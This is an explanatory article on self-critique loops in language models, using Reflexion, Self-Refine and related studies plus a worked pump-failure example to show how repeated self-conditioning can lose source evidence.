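# Reflexion-style self-critique in language models, and whether repeated self-conditioning loses source evidence

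## What is a self-critique loop, and what could it lose?

In a self-critique loop, a language model answers a question, critiques its answer, and then writes a new answer with the critique in view. A language model is a program that takes in text and generates a likely continuation, one word fragment at a time. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the process into four stages: a first answer, a critique that identifies possible flaws, a revision based on the critique, and repetition until a stopping condition is met. Each stage affects the next only through the text it produces, which the model then reads. The model itself does not change.

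*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) popularized self-critique loops with a system that writes down why an attempt failed and reads the note before trying again. *The Reasoning Trap* (Kwan Soo Shin, preprint, May 2026) suggests that such loops may lose evidence when they do not reread it.

### What a model reads when it writes

A language model generates text using its weights and its context window. The weights are numbers set during training, and they hold general knowledge in a form that nobody can look up line by line. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* describes the context window as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. This text can include instructions, questions, attached documents and the results of other programs. Developers measure the window's size in tokens,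 the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and the largest windows of Anthropic's Claude models hold a million tokens.

The prompt is the part of this text that the model receives before it starts to write. Between one call to the model and the next, nothing carries over by itself. A chat program seems to remember because the software supplies the earlier conversation again with every new message, so that each response becomes part of the input for the next. A document that a user attached an hour ago can therefore shape the next answer only if its text is still in the prompt, or if something the model wrote in the meantime has preserved part of it. (A famous document may also have left traces in the weights. A private one will not have.)

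Many self-critique loops run inside agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards a goal, adapt over many steps and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files, with little or no human oversight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers build agents by giving an ordinary language model tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and code called scaffolding that connects the tools to the model. An agent's prompt grows quickly. Anthropic warns users that a programming agent's context window holds every message, every file the agent has read and the output of every command.

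### Why developers ask a model to criticise itself

One reason to use self-critique is that it takes only one more model call, whereas retraining takes many examples and a great deal of computation. A written critique can also be more specific than a score. Shinn and colleagues point out that it can name the action that went wrong and propose another, while a failing score leaves the agent to guess which of its thirty steps was at fault. A model also writes from left to right without revising earlier text, so a second pass lets it review the whole draft. In its guide to chaining prompts, Anthropic recommends such reviews especially for high-stakes work, saying that they catch errors.

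Self-critique assumes that the model can judge its own work competently, and *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) identifies this assumption as common to the whole family of methods. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of language-based feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) name circularity as the main difficulty, since the critic may share the writer's blind spots. They add that if an error comes from something the model does not know, its own feedback cannot reveal what is missing.

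In common usage, a self-critique is any written assessment by a model of its own output that is used to revise that output or guide a later attempt. A model can write one without access to the source evidence, meaning the documents, task statement, observations or data on which the answer should rest. Access to that evidence matters as much as the model's ability to judge. *Self-Reflective Chain-of-Thought (SRCoT)* (2026), which describes a system for writing from retrieved documents, uses the term "self-reflection" more narrowly. There it means checking a draft against evidence and constraints and for missing information, then searching again, revising or declining to answer based on the result.

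### One report, five revisions

Suppose a waterworks has a two-page report on why one of its pumps stopped during the night. A sensor recorded rising vibration for nine days beforehand. A technician found metal flakes in the oil. The voltage was steady and, according to the service log, the crew had lubricated the bearing on schedule. The report concludes that the bearing wore out.

A model reads the report and is asked why the pump stopped. It answers that a bearing wore out, citing nine days of rising vibration and metal flakes in the oil. The software then prompts the model to criticise and rewrite its answer five times. A developer could build this loop in two ways.

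| Version | What the model reads for its first answer | What it reads at each of the five revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | Instructions, question, report | Instructions, question, report, last answer |
| Answer-only | Instructions, question, report | Instructions, question, last answer |

Both versions use self-conditioning, where the model generates new text with its own earlier text as input. Only the rereading version uses re-injection, where the software puts the source evidence back into the prompt at a later step. Developers do this in practice. For very long conversations, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests putting reminders of important context in the user's messages or letting the model fetch that context through a tool.

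The difference between the two versions matters once a revision drops a detail. For example, the model might tighten its prose in the second revision and change "nine days" to "some time". In the rereading version, the figure is still in the prompt, so the third revision can restore it. In the answer-only version, no later step has access to the figure, so although the model may well write a number again, it will be a guess.

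The first answer included nothing from the service log. If a critique at the third revision raises the question of whether the crew neglected the bearing, the rereading model can check the log. The answer-only model has to leave the question open or answer from its training, which probably included many accounts of machines that failed for lack of grease.

Loss is not inevitable. A model that copies its last answer word for word loses nothing further. Critiquing the answer without the report can also help, because contradictions, arithmetic errors and incomprehensible sentences are visible in the answer itself. The two-page report comes to perhaps 1,500 tokens, and a window of a million tokens has room for several hundred copies. For a source this short, leaving it out is a choice by whoever built the loop rather than a necessity.

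The answer-only version is a closed loop because, after the first step, the model receives only its own output and fixed instructions. In an open loop, the source, a tool result or other outside information enters at later steps. A loop can be open without re-injecting the source. If an engineer at the waterworks replied after each revision that the answer was still incomplete, the model would be getting external feedback, meaning information about its attempt that it did not write. That feedback might help the model a good deal, but it would not bring back the nine days.

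Control engineers use these words in the opposite sense, calling a system closed when the results of its actions feed back into it. Tayal and colleagues use "closed loop" this way for robots that receive a report on the outcome of each action. *Self-Reflective Chain-of-Thought (SRCoT)* also has "closed-loop" in its full title, although its system can retrieve new evidence between drafts. Both are open by the definition above. Shin avoids this confusion by using the terms closed and open systems.

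### Three ways the link to the source can fail

The source may be absent from the prompt. The answer-only loop leaves it out by design, but other systems can also lose it when a long task outgrows the context window. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest text first, and that is often the document that began the conversation. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a second technique, compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns. Developers can keep the latest turns word for word, and can write their own summary instructions if the standard summary omits something a later turn needs. OpenAI also offers compaction, but people cannot read its output, so users cannot directly check which details survived. A third technique, described in Anthropic's *Context editing*, clears old tool results from the conversation before the prompt reaches the model. This would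 remove the pump report if it came in as a tool result.

After compaction, the model works from its own account of the report, which is self-conditioning without the source in context. But an agent that still has access to the file can reopen it.

A source can also be present but little used. Suppose the report is in the prompt at all five revisions, but the model only polishes its last answer each time and takes nothing new from the report. The output could then be identical to that of the answer-only loop. One test would be to change "nine days" to "nineteen" in the report halfway through and see whether the answer changes to match. Long prompts make this failure more likely. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls context rot. In its prompting guide, it advises asking the model to quote the relevant passages of a long document before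 starting the task.

In the remaining case, the source is present but contradicts what the model wrote earlier. Suppose the second answer blamed the crew for poor lubrication. At the third revision, the prompt contains both that claim and the service log that refutes it, and the model may keep building on the claim. Agents are prone to a similar mistake. When Shinn and colleagues tested theirs in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks played through text, it commonly acted as if it held an object that it had never picked up. In one of their illustrations, the agent has to clean a pan. It tries to take the pan from a stove burner, and the simulation replies that nothing happens. The agent then tries to clean the pan in the sink, even though that reply was evidence that it had not picked the pan up.

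The remedy depends on whether the source is still in the prompt. If it is missing, the obvious remedy is to re-inject it. If it is already there, another copy might draw the model's attention to it or might have no effect. When the model's earlier text contradicts the source, removing that text may help more than repeating the source. An experiment in which the model never sees the source again is also weak evidence about a system that keeps the source in the prompt throughout.

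### A right answer with the wrong reasons

Accuracy is whether the final answer is correct. Faithfulness to the source is how well the source evidence supports the stated reasoning, whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose the fifth revision in the answer-only loop reads, "A bearing wore out. The crew had fallen behind with lubrication, and the bearing overheated." The answer is still correct, but the service log contradicts the claim about lubrication, and the report doesn't mention overheating. The revision also no longer mentions the vibration readings or the metal flakes. A grader who checked only the cause of the stop would give the first and fifth answers the same mark, but a manager who acted on the fifth might wrongly reprimand the crew for neglecting lubrication.

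This could happen because the headline "a bearing wore out" passes word for word from draft to draft, while the supporting details can be paraphrased at each step. The model's weights may also contribute, since worn bearings are a familiar cause of pump trouble and a model might name one without reading any report. Shin proposes a similar explanation for debates between copies of one model, where the verdict can stay the same while the reasons drift because training has often already supplied the correct verdict.

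A faithful answer can also be wrong. If the technician had mistaken some other debris for metal flakes, an answer that followed the report closely might repeat the mistake. A true statement is faithful only if the source supports it. "Worn bearings are a common cause of pump failure" is true, but nothing in the two pages supports it.

Researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean that the reasoning a model writes down reflects the process that produced its answer. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* cautions that written steps do not guarantee a faithful explanation in this sense. This kind of faithfulness depends on what happens inside the model, so the text alone is not enough to establish it. Faithfulness to the source is easier to check, because a reader who has the report can compare it with the answer line by line.

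## How does Reflexion work, and what did it achieve?

Reflexion adds a self-critique loop to an agent that can attempt the same task several times. After a failed trial (one complete attempt), the agent writes a note called a reflection, and the software adds it to the prompt for the next trial. In the notes to their first code release, Shinn and colleagues called the method "a simple retry technique" that can enhance other approaches rather than replace them. They presented the finished version at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference, with experiments on household tasks, Wikipedia questions and programming.

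### Three models and a short memory

The Actor is the language model that attempts the task. The Evaluator scores the attempt. Depending on the task, it can be another language model, a fixed rule or a comparison with a known answer. The Self-Reflection model turns a failed attempt and its score into advice. In the code that Shinn and colleagues released, the same language model is both the Actor and the Self-Reflection model, with a different prompt for each role.

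Trial number t runs as follows:

1. The Actor works on the task and leaves a trajectory τₜ, the record of its thoughts and actions and the environment's responses.
2. The Evaluator computes a score, rₜ = Mₑ(τₜ), which is often no more than pass or fail.
3. After a failure, the Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory and the score, in some versions together with earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection srₜ.
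4. The software appends srₜ to the memory, resets the task to its starting state and begins trial t + 1.

Shinn and colleagues describe Reflexion in terms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action in a given situation, and training normally changes the policy by adjusting the model's weights. In Reflexion, the policy depends on both the Actor and the memory, θ = {Mₐ, mem}, and only the memory changes. The trajectory serves as short-term memory within a trial, and the reflections as long-term memory between trials.

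Reflexion's long-term memory holds at most Ω reflections in the prompt, usually one to three, because the models of 2023 had small context windows. The household and Wikipedia agents kept three, and the programming agent kept one. When the household agent writes a fourth reflection, the first drops out of the prompt but stays in the log file. Reflexion has no way to select the most useful reflections or remove a misleading one early. The memory also belongs to a single task, so the agent can't use a lesson about finding a mug in one room when it works in another.

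The loop ends when the Evaluator accepts an attempt or when the trials run out. (The published pseudocode has a slip here. It continues while the Evaluator has not passed the attempt *or* trials remain, which would keep the agent working after a success and never let it give up on a failure. The condition has to be *and*.)

What each model reads differs somewhat between the three kinds of task:

| | Household tasks | Wikipedia questions, with search | Programming |
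|---|---|---|---|
| Actor, first trial | Example trajectories, room and task, the trial so far | Instructions, examples, question, the trial so far | Instructions, function signature and description |
| Actor, later trials | The same, plus up to three reflections | The same, plus up to three reflections | Instructions, last program, test results, last reflection, request for the next version |
| Evaluator | Actions and responses of the trial | Final answer and true answer | Program and up to six self-written tests |
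| Self-Reflection model, after a failure | Record of the failed trial, up to three earlier reflections | Instructions, examples, question, record of the failed trial | Instructions, last program, test results |

The column on Wikipedia questions follows the prompts in *Reflexion + ReAct with Gemini 1.5* (2024), a programming notebook that adapts them from the official code. The notebook's reflection prompt has no place for earlier reflections, although the general description of the algorithm includes them. For programming, the paper's appendix repeats the Actor's instruction where the Self-Reflection model's instruction should be. The outline below it lists only an instruction, the program and the test feedback.

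The Actor's prompt therefore includes the task statement at every trial. In the household tasks, it does not include the previous trajectory, so an observation from the first trial can influence the second only if the reflection mentions it or the agent makes it again. For the Wikipedia questions, Shinn and colleagues' code has a setting that gives the next trial the last attempt's full reasoning, the reflection on it, both, or neither.

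### The mug and the desk lamp

The paper's fullest example comes from ALFWorld, the set of simulated household tasks. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp in a room with two desks, six drawers, six shelves and other furniture. It plans to find the mug first, then the lamp. After searching the drawers, it goes to desk 1, where the simulation lists a credit card, a desk lamp, a laptop, a mug, a pen and a pencil. The agent takes the mug.

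At this point the agent only has to switch on the lamp in front of it. Instead it writes that it needs to find a lamp, and tries to go to desk 1, where it already is. Nothing happens. It moves to desk 2, which holds an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils. There it writes that it has found a desk lamp and tries twice to use it, but nothing happens either time and the trial fails.

In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to go there first. In the second trial, it takes three actions: it goes to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp.

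Judging from the log, the agent's mistake in the first trial was to walk away from the lamp. Shinn and colleagues present the case as inefficient planning that the agent recognised and corrected, but the order of the search was hardly the problem, since the successful trial also picks up the mug before using the lamp. The reflection probably helped by carrying the lamp's location into the second trial. The simulation had supplied that location in the first trial, and it remained valid because every object was put back in the same place.

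A reflection can thus help even when its diagnosis is doubtful, but it can also do harm. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) later found agents that kept acting on mistaken reflections from trial to trial.

### Household tasks

The full experiment used 134 ALFWorld environments with six types of task, such as finding a spatula in a drawer or chilling a tomato in the fridge. The Actor was GPT-3 with ReAct, a prompting method in which a model alternates written thoughts with actions. The simulation signals only whether the task is complete, so the agent also needs a way to recognise that it is stuck. For this, Shinn and colleagues used either a language model that classified the trajectory or a simple rule that ended the trial if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions.

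With the simple rule, the Reflexion agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 trials, counting every task it solved in any trial. Extra tries alone raise such a total, so Shinn and colleagues also gave the baseline agent extra trials, resetting the environment without letting it reflect. The baseline stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, and Reflexion's advantage was 22 percentage points.

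The Reflexion paper attributes the gain to two uses of memory. The agent can use a reflection to identify an early mistake in a long trajectory and then avoid it. It can also record where it has already looked in a room with many containers, so that it continues the search across trials. The baseline agent had no such record, and 22% of its trajectories still ended in what the paper calls hallucination, typically acting on an object it did not hold.

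### Wikipedia questions

HotPotQA contains 113,000 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Shinn and colleagues tested agents on random samples of 100 questions. One type of agent used ReAct to search Wikipedia. Another used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. This agent worked either from its training alone or with the correct supporting passages in the prompt.

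After each trial, the software compared the agent's answer with the correct one and told the agent whether they matched. The match had to be exact, so a correct answer in different words could count as a failure. A Reflexion agent kept trying a question until it had failed three times in a row. The baseline agents also tried again, with some randomness in their output, but never solved a question they had failed the first time.

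The paper gives these accuracies for three OpenAI models:

| Agent and model | Baseline | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting passages, text-davinci-003 | 60% | 77% |
| Supporting passages, gpt-3.5-turbo | 57% | 71% |
| Supporting passages, GPT-4 | 68% | 80% |
| Wikipedia search, text-davinci-003 | 30% | 55% |
| Wikipedia search, gpt-3.5-turbo | 26% | 38% |
| Wikipedia search, GPT-4 | 39% | 51% |

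Unlike a plain retry, a retry with a reflection gives the agent some record of its last attempt and a diagnosis of it. To separate the two effects, Shinn and colleagues took an agent that had the supporting passages, gave it its most recent trajectory, and then added a reflection. The reflection raised accuracy by a further 8 percentage points, or about eight more correct answers on 100 questions. The effect is modest, but it is the paper's most direct evidence that writing a diagnosis helps more than rereading the failed attempt.

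The individual logs show how hard it is to credit a particular success to a particular reflection. In one, the agent had to name the role in the television comedy *'Allo 'Allo!* for which an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* was best known. It read the film's cast list, then looked up Gorden Kaye, who was not on it, and gave his role. Its reflection advised searching for Gorden Kaye, the same step that had led to the wrong answer. On the second trial, the agent ignored this advice, looked up Sam Kelly, who was in the cast, and answered correctly.

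In another log, an agent given no articles had to decide which of two musicians, Jonny Craig and Pete Doherty, had belonged to more bands. On the first trial it credited Craig with six bands and Doherty with seven, chose Doherty, and was told this was incorrect. On the second trial it wrote that each had belonged to seven bands, yet concluded that Craig had belonged to more. The grader marked the answer correct, although the stated reasoning did not support it. Because there were only two options, the first verdict had already revealed the answer. Researchers dispute whether feedback based on the true answer allows a fair test of self-critique.

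### Programming with self-written tests

For programming tasks, the agent had no access to the true answer while it worked. Shinn and colleagues asked the model to write tests for the function it had to program, each stating what the function should return for a given input. They discarded tests with invalid syntax and kept at most six. The software ran the program against these tests, and if any failed, the model read the results, wrote a reflection and tried again. The agent submitted its program once all the tests passed or its attempts ran out.

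The verdict therefore depends only partly on external feedback. The model does not decide what the program returns when it runs, but the expected result comes from the model's own reading of the task. If the model misreads the task, the same error can appear in both the test and the program.

The benchmark then graded the submission with its own tests. The score, pass@1, is the percentage of problems for which the one submitted program is correct. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming problems, and Shinn and colleagues also translated parts of both into Rust. They built LeetcodeHardGym from 40 difficult problems that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so that the model could not have memorised the solutions from that data. The baseline was a single attempt by GPT-4.

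| Benchmark | GPT-4, single attempt | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest problems) | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| LeetcodeHardGym, Python | 7.5 | 15.0 |

The score of 91.0 on HumanEval was the best published result at the time and became the paper's best-known number. The doubling on the difficult problems was a small gain in absolute terms, from three solutions out of 40 to six.

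Reflexion did worse than a single attempt on MBPP in Python, which Shinn and colleagues attribute to the tests the agent writes for itself. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed all of these tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. When a wrong program passes, the loop ends and the agent submits it.

This explains why the loop might gain little on MBPP, but not quite why it lost three points. A wrong first program that passes the self-written tests would also have failed as a single attempt. To score below the baseline, the agent must either break correct programs or start with worse drafts by chance. The first is plausible, because the paper reports that on MBPP in Python, 59% of the programs that failed the self-written tests were correct, a larger share than in the other three HumanEval and MBPP experiments. On MBPP in Rust, wrong programs passed the tests at about the same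 rate as in Python, 16%, and Reflexion still gained 4.5 points.

Shinn and colleagues prefer such false alarms to false passes, because an agent can notice in its reflection that a test is mistaken and leave the program unchanged. Whether it does so depends on how well the model judges its own tests.

### What happens without the tests or without the reflection

Shinn and colleagues also used the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust, again with GPT-4, to test the method with one part removed at a time. The Rust compiler gives detailed error messages, so the agent has plenty of feedback to work with.

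| Version | Runs self-written tests | Writes reflections | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | No | No | 0.60 |
| Reflection only | No | Yes | 0.52 |
| Tests only | Yes | No | 0.60 |
| Full Reflexion | Yes | Yes | 0.68 |

Reflection without tests made the programs worse. Shinn and colleagues explain that the agent could not tell whether its current program was correct, so it went through every round of revision and introduced errors into correct programs.

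With tests but no reflection, the model did no better than with a single attempt. The tests and the compiler caught errors in syntax and logic, but the model's corrections did not address them. In the full version, the model explained in words why the tests had failed before rewriting the program, and this seems to have helped it fix the errors they reported.

The result fits the idea that self-critique needs something outside the model's own text, and that raw feedback also needs interpretation. But the evidence is limited. Each eight-point difference is four problems out of 50, and much of it could be due to chance. The appendix also prints the same prompt outline for both reduced versions, including a reflection in the version that supposedly had none, so it is unclear what those agents read. The experiment covers one model and one programming language.

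### Where Reflexion did not help

WebShop is a simulated online shop in which an agent must find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues ran a Reflexion agent on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because it showed no sign of improving. Its reflections were also unhelpful. They concluded that Reflexion cannot solve tasks that need a lot of varied exploration. In ALFWorld, the simulation's responses show the agent which actions are possible, but a shop's search engine returns poor results for an ambiguous query without showing which words would have worked, so the agent has little to base a better plan on. They thought Wikipedia searches were easier because the queries can be less precise.

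Reflexion also failed to help a weak model. With starchat-beta, an open model that was small even for 2023, accuracy on HumanEval was 26% with and without Reflexion, averaged over eight runs. Shinn and colleagues infer that only stronger, larger models can specify their own corrections. Their HotPotQA results suggest that models need some minimum strength to benefit, but that the gains don't keep rising with strength. The oldest of the three OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, gained the most on that benchmark, improving by 25 points with Wikipedia search, compared with 12 for GPT-4.

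The paper also notes that Reflexion has no formal guarantee of success and can settle on a mediocre strategy that small changes do not improve. Self-written tests are hard to get right for functions with random output, functions that call outside services, and programs whose parts run at the same time. The authors considered the short window of recent reflections provisional and suggested that later systems use databases.

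### Reflexion in 2026

Tayal and colleagues' survey extends the Reflexion paper's term "verbal reinforcement" to every method in which feedback in words shapes an agent's behaviour. It sorts these methods by when the feedback takes effect: while developers define the task, while the model works on it, or during training. Reflexion is in the second group, where the survey lists it under experiential memory, which keeps lessons from past episodes, and separates it from self-critique in the narrower sense of revising a single answer. Reflexion stores the raw feedback, while other methods in that category store more processed material. ExpeL extracts general insights by comparing successes with failures, and the Voyager agent builds up a library of skills stored as executable programs.

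The Reflexion agent that scored 91% on HumanEval wrote and ran tests in addition to reflecting verbally. On the Rust problems, reflection without tests lowered the score. The survey therefore overstates the role of reflection when it credits the 91% to verbal self-reflection alone.

Swarms, a framework for building agents, offers Reflexion as a ready-made component called ReflexionAgent, which consists of an actor, an evaluator and a reflector. It uses gpt-5.4 by default, a much later model than those in the original experiments. The evaluator judges each response against quality criteria and returns a score between 0 and 1, whereas evaluation in the 2023 experiments usually relied on a simulation, a known correct answer or running a program. An agent that relies on a model's opinion of its own response lacks much of the external feedback behind the published gains, so those gains are weak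 evidence of how well it will perform.

The name Reflexion is now also used for a longer-lasting kind of memory. One tutorial on the method of Shinn and colleagues describes it as writing transferable lessons that the agent recalls on future tasks, whereas the original agents recalled a reflection only when they attempted the same task again. Karthik Narasimhan and Shunyu Yao, who co-wrote the Reflexion paper, have since co-written a paper on learning from wider experience, *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2025). It is about agents that navigate websites, which often fail on sites they have no experience of.

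## Does self-critique improve answers when no new information comes in?

A model that rereads a question together with its own first answer gets no new information. If its second answer is better, it must have made better use of what was already in its prompt. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the term intrinsic self-correction for a model's attempt to correct its first response without external feedback. The source evidence stays in the prompt throughout, so the experiments below concern accuracy rather than lost evidence.

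When the Reflexion agent reflected on Rust problems without running tests, it solved a smaller share of them. Results in other experiments ranged from large gains on planning puzzles to clear losses when models rated film reviews.

### Checking can be easier than producing

The usual argument for self-critique is that checking an answer often takes less skill than producing one. For example, a writer who must fit thirty given words into one sentence will probably forget a few, but can find the missing ones by checking the sentence against the list.

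Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave models a task of this kind along with six others. The model writes a draft y₀ from the input x, then alternates between two steps:

- Feedback: fbₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)
- Revision: yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

Here M is the model, p_fb and p_refine are instructions with worked examples, and ‖ joins pieces of text. Both prompts contain the input x, so Self-Refine is an open loop even though it has no external feedback. The revision prompt also includes all earlier drafts and critiques. The loop runs for at most four rounds.

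These are the results for GPT-4 on five of the tasks:

| Task | Measure | One pass | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with 20 to 30 given concepts | Coverage of the concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Reply in a dialogue | Judges' preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Judges' preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Making a program faster | Share of programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
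| School mathematics | Share solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The preference figures for dialogue add up to 100, so they appear to be the two sides of one comparison, in which judges chose the revised reply about three times out of four. That is a clear preference, but it doesn't mean the replies became three times as good.

Self-Refine barely improved answers in mathematics. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback step, because ChatGPT's feedback for 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. The gain rose above 5% when an outside source identified which answers were wrong. The models could therefore correct some of their wrong answers, but they rarely detected them on their own.

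The content of the critique also mattered. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific suggestions, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 when it revised without feedback. In *ReBeCA*, Yan, Qu and colleagues (2026) later examined which features of a critique affect the final answer. They ran a fixed number of Self-Refine rounds with Qwen3 models on mathematics and translation, and labelled the text of each round for patterns such as clarity or specificity. Few patterns had an effect that was stable across groups of tasks. Attention to clarity and organisation made a difference only in the second round, and specificity only in the fourth. Prompting for several helpful patterns at once brought no additional gain. The method can't rule out that an unmeasured cause explains these effects, but the result suggests that giving the critic a longer list of instructions is unlikely to help much.

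### When the true answer ends the loop

Huang and colleagues found that 2023 models struggled to correct their reasoning without external feedback and sometimes became less accurate when they tried. GPT-4 and Llama-2 did worse on school mathematics and common-sense questions after self-correction. The models changed some correct answers to wrong ones and carried some errors through their whole chain of reasoning, though stronger models tended to lose less accuracy.

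In several earlier successes, including Reflexion's experiments on Wikipedia questions, the software compared each answer with the true one and ended the loop as soon as they matched. A working system would not have the true answer. According to *Review of Self-Correction for LLMs*, a personal blog post, the gains disappeared when Huang and colleagues made the models decide for themselves whether to keep an answer. Yan and colleagues also list leaking true answers into the loop as a known failing of earlier work.

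Such a stopping rule can have a large effect. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and the software keeps those 70 answers and asks the model to retry the other 30. If the model picks one of the three remaining options at random, it will get about 10 of the 30 right, and accuracy will rise to about 80% without any self-critique. A model that isn't told which answers are correct has to decide which ones to leave alone, and may change some of the 70 correct answers to wrong ones.

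In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on when self-correction works. They found no earlier work in which a model successfully corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted language model. Self-correction worked well with reliable external feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task), and on some tasks exceptionally suited to it. They also asked whether self-correction could improve on the best first answer a model can give, which is a harder standard than improving on a careless draft.

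Some of these failures may happen because a model has the same blind spots when it critiques an answer as when it writes one. In the survey by Tayal and colleagues, reasoning improved when a separately trained critic replaced the model's own critique, and smaller models were especially likely to get worse when they corrected themselves. In 2023 tests of plan checking, models approved many bad plans, missing nearly all of the errors.

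The findings from 2023 and 2024 come from models that are now several generations old. Researchers have since reported large gains from self-critique on tasks where a model can check each step against written rules. Developers also now train many models to question and revise their reasoning before answering, so the first answer may already include some self-correction.

### Plans that a model can check step by step

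The strongest recent evidence for intrinsic self-correction comes from planning. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) tested models on Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which a robot hand turns one arrangement of blocks into another. Formal rules define every action. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and the block is on the table with nothing on top of it.

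The model writes a plan and then critiques it. For each action, it is prompted to look up the preconditions, decide whether they hold, and write down the resulting state. If the model judges the plan correct, the loop ends. Otherwise, the rejected plan and its critique go into the next planning prompt, for up to ten rounds. A separate program grades the final plan, but the model never receives the result.

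On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 49.8% to 85.5%, or to 89.3% with a majority vote among five critiques of each plan. Accuracy was 91.5% when the grading program supplied the feedback instead, so the model's own critique was nearly as useful as a perfect checker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld.

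Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the critique prompt, using 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks:

| What the critique prompt contains | First plan correct | Correct after ten rounds | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the puzzle, three-step check of each action | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| Three-step check, no rules | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Instruction to verify each action, no rules | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4,100 |
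| Instruction to reason through the plan, no rules | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3,400 |

Nearly all of the gain disappeared without an instruction to verify each action. The number of calls also fell, because the model approved its plans sooner. Evidently, a general request to evaluate the plan led to a superficial check, and the model had to check the actions one at a time to find its mistakes.

Leaving the rules out of the critique prompt lowered the score by about five points. The rules are part of the source evidence, so this drop is a partial measure of how much rereading the evidence helps the critique. The drop might be larger for a less famous puzzle, since a model has probably learned the rules of Blocksworld in training.

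The most common remaining error was accepting a bad plan. The model very rarely rejected a good one, so the loop had few chances to make correct answers wrong. On a version of the puzzle with misleading names for the actions and objects, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 37.8%. Accuracy was no higher with feedback from the grading program, at 37.3%, which suggests that the model's difficulty there was writing a better plan rather than checking one.

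These results compare a single plan with a full loop of about six calls per problem, and the tables do not show what the same number of independent plans would have achieved. The 85.5% and 89.3% results also used eight worked examples of critiques whose verdicts agreed with the grading program, which gave the model some outside help in advance. The results for Claude and GPT-4o did not depend on such examples. Bohnet and colleagues point out that planning differs from most reasoning tasks because its rules define exactly what makes a step valid. Planning therefore fits Kamoi and colleagues' category of tasks exceptionally suited to self-correction, and the results are weaker evidence about self-critique of an essay or a diagnosis.

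### Finding the first wrong step

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why some critiques help much more than others. It treats a solution as a sequence of n steps. If a model gets each step right with probability at most p, its chance of getting the whole solution right is at most pⁿ. For 50 steps at 90% each, that is about half a percent, so sampling independent solutions would take around 200 attempts on average to get a correct one.

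A critique can rule out whole groups of solutions at once. Suppose a problem has 20 steps with two options at each, which gives 1,048,576 possible solutions. A verdict that one complete solution is wrong rules out only that solution, while a correct remark that its first step is wrong rules out all 524,288 solutions that start the same way.

In Wolf and colleagues' model, each reflection on a failed attempt marks one step as invalid, and each mark makes the model less likely to take that step again. If h is the solution so far and a is a possible next step, the score of a becomes

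ℓ(a | h) = ℓ₀(a | h) − η · n(h, a),

where ℓ₀ is the original score, n(h, a) is the number of marks, and η is the strength of the update. Each mark multiplies the relative likelihood of the step by e^(−η). In a simplified version where a reflection names the first wrong step with probability p_r and the last correct step otherwise, the best update strength is η = log(p_r / (1 − p_r)). A critic that is right three times out of four should thus cut the relative likelihood of a marked step to a third.

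The main theorem depends on four assumptions:

- At every point on a correct path, the model has at least probability γ of taking a correct next step.
- Once the same first error has occurred in m_r failed attempts, a reflection on it names that error with probability at least p_r.
- The model responds to marks by lowering the score as described above.
- The model never resumes from a partial solution that contains a marked step.

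If they hold, and each step has at most W options, then with probability at least 1 − δ a correct solution appears within

T = Õ( nWm_r + (nW / (p_r η)) · log(1/γ) + (1/p_r²) · log(1/δ) )

attempts, where Õ means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The important feature is that T grows in proportion to n, whereas the number of independent attempts can grow exponentially with n.

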